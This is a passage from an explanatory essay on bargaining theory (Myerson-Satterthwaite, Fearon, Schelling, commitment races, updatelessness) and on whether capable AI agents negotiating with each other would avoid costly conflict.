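So far Alice and Bob have known each other's patience and alternatives. In Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), Bob is either more or less patient, and Alice doesn't know which. The equilibrium is typically unique, but it depends on her initial belief about him. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* adds the possibility of stubborn players who never change their opening demands. Alice then does about as well as she would if she knew Bob was the more patient type. For example, if his discount factor could be either 0.90 or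 0.95, she can expect about half the pie even when it is 0.90, where full information would have given her two thirds. An impatient Bob therefore has no reason to reveal his type.

Private information can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose Alice owns a block of computing time that Bob wants to buy, and each player's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever Bob's value is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure this if both players are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The same is true whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible.

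The proof covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both players for their true values, work out what each would have done in that game, and impose the result. If Bob could gain by lying to the broker, he could have gained in the original game by acting as if he had the false value, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which each player does best by being honest.

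A buyer with a high value will pretend to have a low one unless honesty gets him a good enough deal, and the seller needs a similar inducement. In this example, both can be induced to be honest only if the gap between their values averages at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. The gap averages only 1/3 over all the pairs in which the buyer's value is higher, so the average can reach 1/2 only if some trades with small gaps don't happen.

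The best possible procedure produces a trade only when Bob's value exceeds Alice's by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain is then 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64. Trading whenever Bob's value is higher would give an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The best procedure therefore achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, each of which would have gained less than 1/4.

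A simple game reaches this limit. Both players name a price, and if Bob's is higher they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, Alice asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and Bob bids two thirds of his value plus 1/12. If her value is 0.4 and his is 0.6, she asks for 0.52 and he bids 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. A profit-seeking broker who controlled the only channel for trade would block more deals, allowing a trade only when Bob's value exceeded Alice's by at least 1/2, which halves the possible gains.

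The 84% is the most that even perfect reasoners can achieve under Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumptions, so better reasoning can't raise it. One of those assumptions is that the parties are indifferent to risk, and Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if they are sufficiently averse to it. The obstacle to efficient trade would also disappear if Alice and Bob could prove their values to each other. They would still have to agree on a price, because every price between their values of 0.4 and 0.6 is efficient.

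### Why rational states might fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war, an outside option that hurts both sides. War destroys resources, so both states could do better by agreeing beforehand to a division like the one they expect from fighting. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding such a deal.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 65% chance of winning, A expects 65 − 10 = 55 from war and B expects 35 − 10 = 25. Any division that gives A between 55 and 75 is better for both than fighting. This bargaining range is 20 wide, which equals the combined cost of the war. Suppose instead that A puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A won't accept less than 70 and B won't accept less than 40, which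 adds up to 110, so no split satisfies both. Bargaining fails because their estimates differ by 30 points and peace saves only 20.

Fearon argues that such a disagreement doesn't explain war by itself. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's claim that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If A and B disagree, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, and each should take the other's confidence as evidence. They could agree on the odds and recover the bargaining range by sharing what they know. Fearon allows that analysts with the same facts may still reach different conclusions because war is complicated, but he counts this as a limit on their rationality. More capable analysts would presumably make fewer such errors.

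But states have reasons not to share their private information. A state that looks stronger gets a better deal, so other states discount its claims about its own strength. Fearon proves this for a model in which B can make any announcement before A makes its demand. If some announcement would reduce the demand, B would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so A learns nothing. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but partly because they create a real risk of war.

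War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B are bargaining over something worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war. War would do 10 worth of damage to A, but A doesn't know whether it would do 5 or 25 to B, and thinks these equally likely. To avoid war, B would give up 55 in either case, and 75 if the damage to it would be 25. If A demands 55, it gets 55 for certain. If A demands 75, it has an even chance of getting 75 or fighting a war worth 40 to it, which averages 57.5. A rational A therefore demands 75 and accepts a 50% chance of war. If A could verify how much damage war would do to B, it would demand 55 or 75 accordingly and average 65. B would gain nothing by allowing an inspection, because A makes the only offer and takes the whole benefit of avoiding war.

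### Disclosure with conditions attached

If agents can prove what they know, they may have to reveal it. The strongest agents gain by proving their strength, so others infer that an agent that stays silent isn't among the strongest. The next strongest then gain by proving theirs, and so on, in a process economists call unraveling.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where unraveling fails. A country could prevent a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that its rival could attack. So the country refuses the inspection, and the two go to war if the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough.

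Their remedy extends the programs that read each other, described earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country submits a device that reveals the country's secrets only if the other country's device will also reveal its country's secrets and carry out an agreed policy. Here the policy would divide the territory according to military strength and rule out an attack on the weak point. A country that submits any other device learns nothing and faces a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable payoffs, efficient ones included, that leave every type of player at least as well off as the punishment would.

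Alice and Bob could use such devices to trade the computing time. Their programs would exchange true values and, whenever Bob's value was higher than Alice's, trade at the price halfway between them. This would achieve all the possible gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because neither player can report a false value.

The proof assumes that the players share the same initial probabilities for each other's private information, that nobody can disclose something false, and that each device can respond to the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities. The result also establishes only which equilibria exist, without determining which one the players will reach. Devices that trade at a price one tenth of the way from Alice's value to Bob's form an equilibrium, as do devices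 that trade nine tenths of the way. If Alice submits a device for a high price and Bob submits one for a low price, each device treats the other as a deviator. The players then face the same problem as in the Nash demand game, even though private information isn't the cause.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask whether artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, would use such methods. For example, they could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and pass back only the information needed for a deal. The paper gives three reasons why this might not happen. Building more transparent successors could take time that an agent in a close contest can't spare. Early systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other. And an agent's willingness to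 fight might depend on so many things that it could only be discovered by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. These obstacles are plausible, but the paper's argument doesn't establish how likely each is. The first two should matter less as the agents mature.

### Different starting beliefs

Harsanyi's claim that the same information leads to the same beliefs requires agents to start from the same prior, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that separately developed AI systems may have different priors. Many priors are reasonable, and no rule of rationality selects one. In machine learning, a system's prior could depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights, or on which opponents it happened to meet in training. Torges calls this the prior selection problem. With different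 priors, one agent might believe that its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

More evidence about how an agent has behaved doesn't always help show whether its threat is real. Suppose Bob threatens to cut off a service unless Alice pays him 10. Losing the service would cost her 30, so she should pay if she thinks the chance that he means it is above one third. She has watched him hold firm in ten small disputes. He may always carry out his threats, or he may hold firm when little is at stake, to build a reputation, and back down when it matters. She would have seen the same behavior either way, so under Bayes' rule the ten disputes don't change her odds between the two explanations. If she started out thinking there was a 20% chance that he always carries out his threats, she still thinks so and refuses. An equally careful agent that started at 80% would pay. Bob may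 make the threat because he expects Alice to pay, and then have to carry it out when she refuses.

If Alice could read Bob's code, she might find out whether he means what he says. But reading code won't settle some disputed questions, such as how untested weapons would perform or what an agent will do in a situation it has never faced. Alice and Bob could share every file they have and still disagree about Alice's chance of winning, with Alice putting it at 80% and Bob at 50%. On Fearon's view, one of them must be less than fully rational, but Torges's argument implies that both could be rational.

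Agents that disagree about the odds can sometimes bet on them, like the owners of Critch's robot. A and B could simulate the war and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. A would expect 80 from this and B 50, compared with 70 and 40 from a real war. The loser would have to be bound to accept the result, and both would need to trust the simulation. Agents with different beliefs about the weapons may well disagree about how to simulate them. Torges similarly argues that any choice of a shared prior favours one side, so the agents would have to bargain over that as well.

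### Which failures verification removes

Verification here means being able to check another agent's private information and commitments. The table applies it to the causes of failure above and to some others from Fearon and from Clifton and colleagues.

| Cause of failure | Effect of better verification |
|---|---|
| One side's strength, costs or values are secret | Removes it, if the owner is willing to disclose |
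| Disclosure would expose a weakness | Removes it, if disclosure can depend on a binding promise not to exploit the weakness |
| One side expects the other to break the deal, for example after growing stronger | Removes it, if the promise can be made binding |
| The agents reason differently from the same facts | Little direct effect, though better reasoning helps |
| The agents start from different priors | Removes it only for questions that inspection can answer |
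| The agents make incompatible demands | Leaves it in place |
| One agent wants to harm the other, or would rather punish it forever than compromise | Leaves it in place, though it may give earlier warning |

Clifton and colleagues say that strong powers of commitment and disclosure don't solve the problem of incompatible demands, because an agent will sometimes have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives an example that starts from a "mock fight", in which each side takes a share equal to its chance of winning. In Fearon's setting, if both sides agree that A has a 65% chance of winning, A would get 65. But A could hold out for 74 and B for 44, and each could truthfully say that the other would do better by accepting than by fighting.

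Partial progress on verification could even make conflict worse. Clifton and colleagues point out that if commitments become more credible, agents may threaten each other more often, and the losses from the threats they carry out could exceed the gains from the deals that credibility makes possible.

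## Commitments made before the other side's are known

An agent may commit itself before it knows what the other side has committed to, because the first to commit often gets the better deal. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both prefer any price within some range to no sale. Each would give way rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation fixes the price. A party who can make himself unable to give way therefore gets the better price.

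Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He can say that he won't go higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore really refuse, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The seller might still track down the third party and pay for the buyer's release. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it used in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

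Skill isn't always an advantage in this kind of contest. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem that obstinate. An AI agent might not have this difficulty if it could rewrite its own code to be obstinate and let others check the new code.

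Schelling also described how the tactic fails. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. If the parties talk face to face, the first to make such an offer wins. But if they bargain by letter and the vow binds from the moment of signing, the buyer might sign for $16,000 when the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, although either price would have suited them both. A party who is known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because the other side's letter can't deter him.

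### Two demands of sixty

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 without knowing the other's demand.

| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| Alice demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability Alice assigns to Bob demanding 60. A demand of 40 always succeeds, so it is worth 40 to her. A demand of 60 is worth 60(1 − q), which is more than 40 whenever q is below one third. If Alice puts q at one quarter, she expects 45 from demanding 60, so she demands it. If Bob assigns the same probability to Alice demanding 60, he demands 60 as well, and both get nothing.

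Each did what was best given what they believed. More thought doesn't obviously help them. If Alice works out that Bob is in her position and will demand 60, she should ask for 40. But Bob can work out the same about her, and if he is going to ask for 40, she should ask for 60. Their reasoning reaches a stable point only if each demands 60 with probability one third and expects the same of the other. Even then, both demand 60 one time in nine.

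Alice could avoid a clash by looking at Bob's demand before making her own. If looking had no effect on Bob's demand, she would get 60 three times in four and 40 otherwise, for an average of 55. But if Bob knows that she will look, he can demand 60 and count on her to settle for 40, which is less than the 45 she expects from committing without looking. With these numbers, she should look unless she thinks Bob is more than two-thirds likely to find out and take advantage of it.

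### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when agents are under this pressure to commit early. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, so how a situation came about makes no difference to them. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, unless it fears for its reputation, because resisting would only leave it worse off. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other. An agent that has predicted its rival's commitment will adapt to it even before the rival has made it, so "first" here doesn't refer to clock time.

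The danger is that agents commit before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. In the data centre described earlier, the Nash solution gave Alice 66.7% of the capacity and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave her 61.8%. If Alice followed the first and Bob the second, she could claim what she thought she was due and Bob would punish her for it.

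Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents can fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment. They would all gain if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing a little sooner, so they commit while they know too little. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to that threat.

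Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, while an AI system might only have to alter its code to do the same. He also thinks reputation may restrain AI systems less than people, partly because a single threat could be so devastating. He grants that reputation outweighs the gains from bullying in most ordinary dealings, so his argument is strongest for rare encounters with very high stakes. He describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is big.

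*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed a simple solution in which an agent doesn't simulate the other side until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. Refusing to simulate the other side protects an agent from pressure, but two agents that both refuse are in the same position as Alice and Bob with their demands of 60. The author kept a narrower claim that well-designed commitments can stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

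A reader of DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining worked out a commitment of this kind. Each side demands 51 out of 100 and destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Two such agents end up with 47 each, so they lose only 6 between them. Under the same rule, demands of 60 leave each agent with 20. But making clashes less destructive can make them more frequent. If a clash leaves each agent with 20 instead of nothing, demanding 60 is worthwhile whenever the other's chance of doing so is below one half, up from one third.

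### A model with partial commitments

In the 60/40 game, each agent commits once, to a fixed number. DiGiovanni's 2026 model allows commitments that come in stages and depend on what the other agent does. It divides time at T, the first moment when each agent knows the single program the other has committed to. T depends on when the agents choose their programs and finish checking each other's, so it isn't an outside deadline.

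After T, the programs bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's deliberately simple example, a program demands 100% if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept this. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50%, and it fights if the two disagree. This program takes everything from one that gives way to any firm demand, but fights one that insists on 60%.

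Before T, an agent can commit, open or close a channel of information, or prepare. It can commit partially, without settling on one program. For example, it might rule out ever accepting less than 50%, hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put strong norms of impartiality into a model spec that others can audit. This lets it influence the other agent early and decide the rest when it knows more. Schelling described a human version, in which a negotiator sends a messenger with fixed instructions and stays too far away to change them in time.

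A channel of information might be a server that both agents trust, through which each learns whether the other has committed. Alice may have a good reason to close her channel. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will run it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand that her program would refuse, but only if he expects this to change her behaviour. If he can see that she has stopped listening, he has less reason to commit, because his commitment can't influence her. Schelling's letter-writer who is out of reach has the same advantage. DiGiovanni calls closing the channel risky, because Bob might do it too.

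Preparing covers everything else, such as thinking about strategy or developing interpretability tools. These tools could let the other agent verify a commitment by examining an AI system's internals.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Two firm demands of 60 are not an equilibrium, because either agent would do better by asking for 40. A theory that considered only equilibria would therefore allow for a clash between agents that randomise, as in the one-in-nine case above, but not for one between agents that both firmly demand 60 because each has misjudged the other. Equilibrium is a reasonable prediction only if something has made the agents' beliefs about each other accurate. Inspection would do this, but an agent that inspects before committing may get a worse deal, so it has a reason to commit while it is still uncertain. Past behaviour is a weaker guide,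 because the earlier disputes may have been much smaller and the other agent may have changed its strategy since.

The model makes some large simplifications. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Only two agents interact at a time, so the model doesn't explicitly cover reputation. It also omits the strategic choices of the people who develop the agents. DiGiovanni expects that adding private information and less credible commitments wouldn't much change which remedies look most promising. Leaving out reputation seems more serious for predicting how often agents would clash, since Kokotajlo himself thinks reputation usually keeps threats in check.

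### Why readiness to back down invites higher demands

Programs that can react to each other seem to give Bob an easy way to avoid a clash. His program could demand 60 and drop to 40 if that conflicts with Alice's demand. This works well for him if Alice's program doesn't react to this fallback, since he gets 60 when she demands 40 and 40 when she demands 60.

But Alice can write her program to check whether Bob's backs down, and to demand 60 if it does. This is safe for her because a program that backs down never clashes with hers. Bob then gets 40 for certain, which is less than the 45 he expects from an unconditional demand for 60. If his program accepted any share, however small, she could demand 99.

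Bob has the same problem if he looks at Alice's program before choosing his own. DiGiovanni notes that a program could respond to whether the other agent checked it before locking in a program. Alice's program could demand more from Bob if he checked, since he probably did so in order to adapt. More generally, DiGiovanni writes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an agent that waits until it knows the other's demand has lost the chance to influence that demand by committing first.

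It can still be rational for Bob to back down. Doing so guarantees him 40, which is 5 less than he would get on average by holding firm, and a cautious agent might accept that trade. The agents clash only if both refuse it. Some proposals try to make the trade unnecessary, either through a shared policy of fair demands or, as in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, through strategies that limit how badly a failed negotiation can end.

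### Updatelessness

Some decision theorists think that updateless agents would have no need to race to commit. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its present information. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first but knows how she will respond. Alice scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

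If the predictor dares, an ordinary Alice swerves, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares. An updateless Alice follows the policy that would have been best to choose before the predictor moved. That policy is to dare whatever happens, since a predictor who foresees it will swerve. She would stick to it even if she saw the predictor dare.

Updatelessness seems to remove the need to commit early. If Alice can always act as a wiser version of her past self would have wanted, she can keep thinking without giving Bob leverage over her. DiGiovanni partly agrees. He thinks agents may avoid commitments that overlook something obvious if they can be updateless and can prove it to each other, though he considers these big assumptions.

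But he argues they could still clash. Two updateless agents each avoid basing their demands on the other's, so they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will dare if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they may start from different priors, so both may dare. Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updatelessness, makes the same argument.

The 60/40 game shows how this could happen. Suppose Alice starts out believing that Bob has a one-quarter chance of demanding 60 no matter what, and that otherwise he will adapt to her policy. She expects 45 from a policy of insisting on 60, but only 40 from a policy of giving way when necessary, because even a Bob who adapts will then demand 60. An updateless Alice therefore insists on 60, and goes on insisting after she learns that Bob has demanded 60. If Bob started with the same beliefs about her, both get nothing,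 even though both could foresee the clash.

Soto sometimes described updateless agents as scared to learn. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Learning could harm it only if another agent punished it for learning, and Yudkowsky thinks the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

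Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said his argument is about whether Alice lets her demand depend on what she learns. If she reads Bob's demand for 60 and still demands 60, reading it does her no harm but doesn't prevent the clash. If she lowers her demand to 40, she avoids the clash, but Bob gains by demanding 60, which gives him a reason to do it. Soto argues that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, when to allow this kind of dependence. Agents with different priors will answer differently, and their policies may conflict. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent gains nothing from ignorance as such, but the agents still need some way to arrive at compatible policies.

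### Revising an early policy

A policy chosen early may also rest on beliefs that leave out something important. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short overview last edited in 2026, describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In the version by Macé and colleagues, an agent that thinks of a new possibility asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start. It then uses those corrected beliefs to choose the best policy still open to it.

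Suppose Alice plans always to dare, and it has never occurred to her that the predictor might be crazy and dare no matter what her policy is. Then she sees the predictor dare, and the possibility occurs to her. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of one half, always daring was worth −5 on average, while swerving is worth −1. She therefore swerves, as she would for any probability above one tenth.

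This openness can be exploited. A normal predictor can foresee that daring will make Alice think of the crazy one and swerve, so he dares. If she had ignored the new possibility, he would have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't, in general, both follow the policy that is best by its corrected beliefs and be immune to such exploitation. They think it is better to follow that policy and accept the risk.

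DiGiovanni agrees that open-minded updatelessness would help an agent that commits to one impartial bargaining solution because it never considered another. But this approach wouldn't help two agents that have considered every solution and still expect each other to give way.

### How much depends on the starting beliefs

These models show that conflict can follow from individually sensible choices, even when neither agent has private information, but not how often it would. In the 60/40 game, the outcome depends on each agent's estimate of the chance that the other will demand 60. If both estimate 25%, both demand 60 and clash. If both estimate 40%, both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. If one estimates 25% and the other 40%, they divide the whole 100 without conflict.

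The harm a clash would do also matters. If a clash left each agent with a loss of 40 instead of with nothing, demanding 60 would be worthwhile only if the other's chance of doing the same was below 20%, so two agents who each put that chance at 25% would both ask for 40. But each might also reason that the other now has more to lose from a clash and will surely back down, which makes demanding 60 attractive again. Soto is unsure how common the beliefs that lead to a clash would be.

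## Arguments over whether more capable agents would agree

Theorists disagree about whether very capable agents would hold the beliefs that lead to a clash. Optimists think agents who reason well enough would foresee a clash and avoid it, and could verify and enforce deals far more easily than people can. Sceptics accept much of this, but think the same skills help each agent press for a larger share.

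### Why capable agents might agree

Two agents who fight over a resource would usually both have preferred some division of it. The better they reason, the stranger it seems that they would miss such a division. Yudkowsky reached this view through the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suspected that two perfectly rational players would find a way out of mutual defection, and his search for one led him to timeless decision theory, under which players who know that they reason alike can cooperate. He recommends the same suspicion towards commitment races, doubting that the first of the brilliant agents to make some move would get $9 out of $10, especially if it has less computing power.

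The computer scientist Wei Dai expects AI agents to coordinate much more easily than people do because they could enforce agreements better, for example by merging into one new agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. When another writer suggested that bargaining is a big obstacle to human cooperation, Wei Dai answered that enforcing deals is usually harder. He gave the example of a large company, where everyone might gladly agree to stop shirking and infighting but nobody could enforce the agreement. He also argued that academics concentrate on publishing papers, even when other problems matter more, partly because a university can easily check who has published.

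He applied the same point to war. Suppose country A would conquer country B with a probability of 90%, and a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, but only if they could bind themselves to the result. Otherwise, A would invade even if the die favoured B, and would end up conquering B 99% of the time.

This is a strong argument about enforcement, but it doesn't settle the bargaining. B could refuse to roll unless the die gave it better odds than a war would, and A might still prefer such a die to fighting. Merging agents also have to agree on how much weight the new agent gives to each side's goals, which Critch's theorem left open. Wei Dai himself is less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and finds it plausible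 that everyone will try to win the race by committing as cleverly as they can.

A related argument in economics goes back to Ronald Coase. If bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off, without regulation. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI agents could make bargaining that cheap. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In one example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child charges diesel trucks a fee for using their street, and each truck's agent instantly works out whether a detour would cost less. *The Coasean Singularity* similarly predicts that agents will cut the costs of doing business in digital markets.

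Krier discusses one case where easy communication isn't enough. Suppose a developer needs the consent of all ten homeowners and would pay up to $800,000 in total, while each homeowner would accept $50,000. The deal would create a $300,000 gain. But if three homeowners hold out for $200,000 each, the total comes to $950,000 and the deal fails. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a club. Each privately enters a minimum price, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He says that padding your minimum wouldn't raise your payment. That is doubtful when everyone has to consent, because the common price must then cover the highest minimum, so the person who entered it can push the price up. He also proposes taxing each owner on the price they claim, which deals with this problem better.

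Even if the club is honest, it and the developer must still agree on a total between $500,000 and $800,000. Their agents can find that range in a second, but the developer still wants the lowest figure and the club wants the highest. Krier also accepts that someone must first decide who holds which rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, since this determines who pays whom. He leaves that choice to law and democratic politics, and relies on the state to enforce contracts. AI systems that negotiate for rival governments might have no higher authority to assign rights or enforce agreements.

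Agents might also agree because they were made in similar ways. Krier expects many of them to descend from a few large models. Torges adds that competing developers might all install the same bargaining module from an outside supplier, or adjust their systems from one release to the next until the systems cooperated. But he notes that the same training procedure can produce incompatible rules when the random starting weights differ. Kokotajlo hopes agents will learn from history, since people from many cultures have worked out ideas of fairness that are hard to exploit. Wei Dai replied that people often give in to bluffs and governments often negotiate with terrorists, so agents that learn from people could pick up those habits. Kokotajlo still expects AI systems to handle these problems better than people do, though he considers the risk serious enough to make it one of his top priorities.

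### Rejecting unfair offers just often enough

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist unfair demands without always rejecting them. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and Bob thinks $5 each is fair. If Alice demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, Bob agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. For any demand d above the fair share f, Bob agrees with a probability just under f/d.

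| Alice demands | Bob agrees (just under) | Alice expects (just under) | Bob expects (about) | Value lost (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | 29% |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | 38% |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

Alice can't avoid this by committing first. Even if she commits to demanding $6 before Bob has thought about the matter, he still accepts slightly less than five times in six. The policy costs Bob money on average when he faces a demand for $6, because he would get $4 by always accepting. But if Alice can predict that he will follow the policy, she has no reason to demand $6, and he gets $5. He also avoids open-ended punishment, such as the war between bully-haters in Kokotajlo's example.

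The policy deters people who are trying to exploit Bob, but Alice may demand $6 because she sincerely believes it is her fair share. Bob would still turn her down about one time in six, so they would lose about a sixth of the $10 on average. Alice would expect $5 and Bob $3.33, instead of the $6 and $4 they would get if Bob accepted.

They lose more when their ideas of fairness are further apart. In the data centre example, Alice claims 66.7% of the capacity under Nash's rule and Bob thinks she is due 61.8% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under Yudkowsky's policy, Bob agrees about 93% of the time, whereas two agents with locked-in demands would certainly clash. If she claims 98.4% under the utilitarian rule and he thinks she is due 22.1% under the egalitarian rule, he agrees only 22% of the time. So the policy works well if capable agents come to similar views about fairness, but helps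 much less if their views are far apart.

The policy also has to account for agents who give in. Suppose half the agents Alice might meet accept a demand for $6, and the other half follow Bob's policy. Alice then gains by demanding $6, because she expects to get about $5.50. To deter her, the other half would have to accept the demand less than 67% of the time, and they would then lose a third of the value whenever they met someone who honestly thought $6 was fair. If more than five sixths of agents give in, the rest can't deter her even by always refusing. Stastny and colleagues see a basic trade-off between being hard to exploit and cooperating with agents who have other norms.

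### Stepping down until the two sides meet

Yudkowsky's other proposal has agents accept a smaller, certain loss instead of risking total failure. Each agent first proposes the efficient outcome it considers fair. If the proposals differ, each agent works down a list of outcomes, each one worse for itself than the last and also slightly worse for the other side. The agents settle on the outcome where their lists meet. If the lists never meet, the agents get what they would have had without an agreement.

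Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units. Alice thinks she should get 60 and Bob 40, while Bob thinks they should get 50 each. Each agent lists possible splits, starting with the one they think is right. With each step down the list, that agent's own share falls by 1 unit and the other's falls by 0.1. After about eleven steps each, the lists meet at roughly 49 for Alice and 39 for Bob, wasting about 12 units. If the 0.1 penalty to the other's share were close to zero, they would end up near 50 and 40. Each would then get what the other thought they deserved, and only the disputed 10 units would be wasted.

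The penalty makes exaggeration unprofitable. If Alice opened with a claim to 70, the lists would meet at about 48 for her and 28 for Bob. She would lose one unit and Bob 11. A larger penalty deters exaggeration more but wastes more when the disagreement is honest. Yudkowsky's illustration runs (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the other side loses half as much as the agent who concedes. With that ratio, Alice and Bob would meet at 40 and 30.

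In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that agents who agree to use this procedure avoid conflict and gain nothing by demanding more, but points out that an agent may do better by refusing to use it. Suppose Alice thinks that, without the procedure, Bob will give in to a demand for 60 nine times out of ten, and that otherwise both will get nothing, so she expects 54 on average. If she agrees to use the procedure, Bob no longer has to fear conflict and confidently claims 50, which leaves her with 49, so she refuses.

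Bob could promise to claim no more if Alice joins than he would have claimed if she had stayed out. If Alice believed him, she would expect to get 60 nine times out of ten and 49 otherwise, an average of about 59, and she would join. But this promise is unusually hard to verify, because checking that Bob will run a particular program wouldn't tell her what he would have claimed if she had stayed out. DiGiovanni suspects that an agent in Alice's position shouldn't be so confident that the other will give in. If she thought Bob would give in only three times in four, she would expect 45 without the procedure and would prefer to join.

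### Whether they would share a procedure

Both of Yudkowsky's proposals depend on what the other agent does. DiGiovanni considers two reasons it might cooperate. One is that Alice, the other agent, will see Bob's fair policy and choose her best reply. But Bob chose his policy without looking at Alice's so that she couldn't exploit him, and she may likewise demand 60 whatever his policy is. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, Kokotajlo pointed out that Alice can't exploit Bob if he never gives in, since she gains nothing from the clash. They agreed that this does little to help Bob if she carries out her threat anyway.

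Another argument for agreement is that capable agents might converge on the same way of making decisions, and so on the same idea of a fair demand. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a procedure for bargaining. Two updateless agents, for example, could still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, and use different shortcuts for calculations too large to do exactly. DiGiovanni also sees no neutral test agents could use to determine which decision theory is best, so it's unclear that they would share even that.

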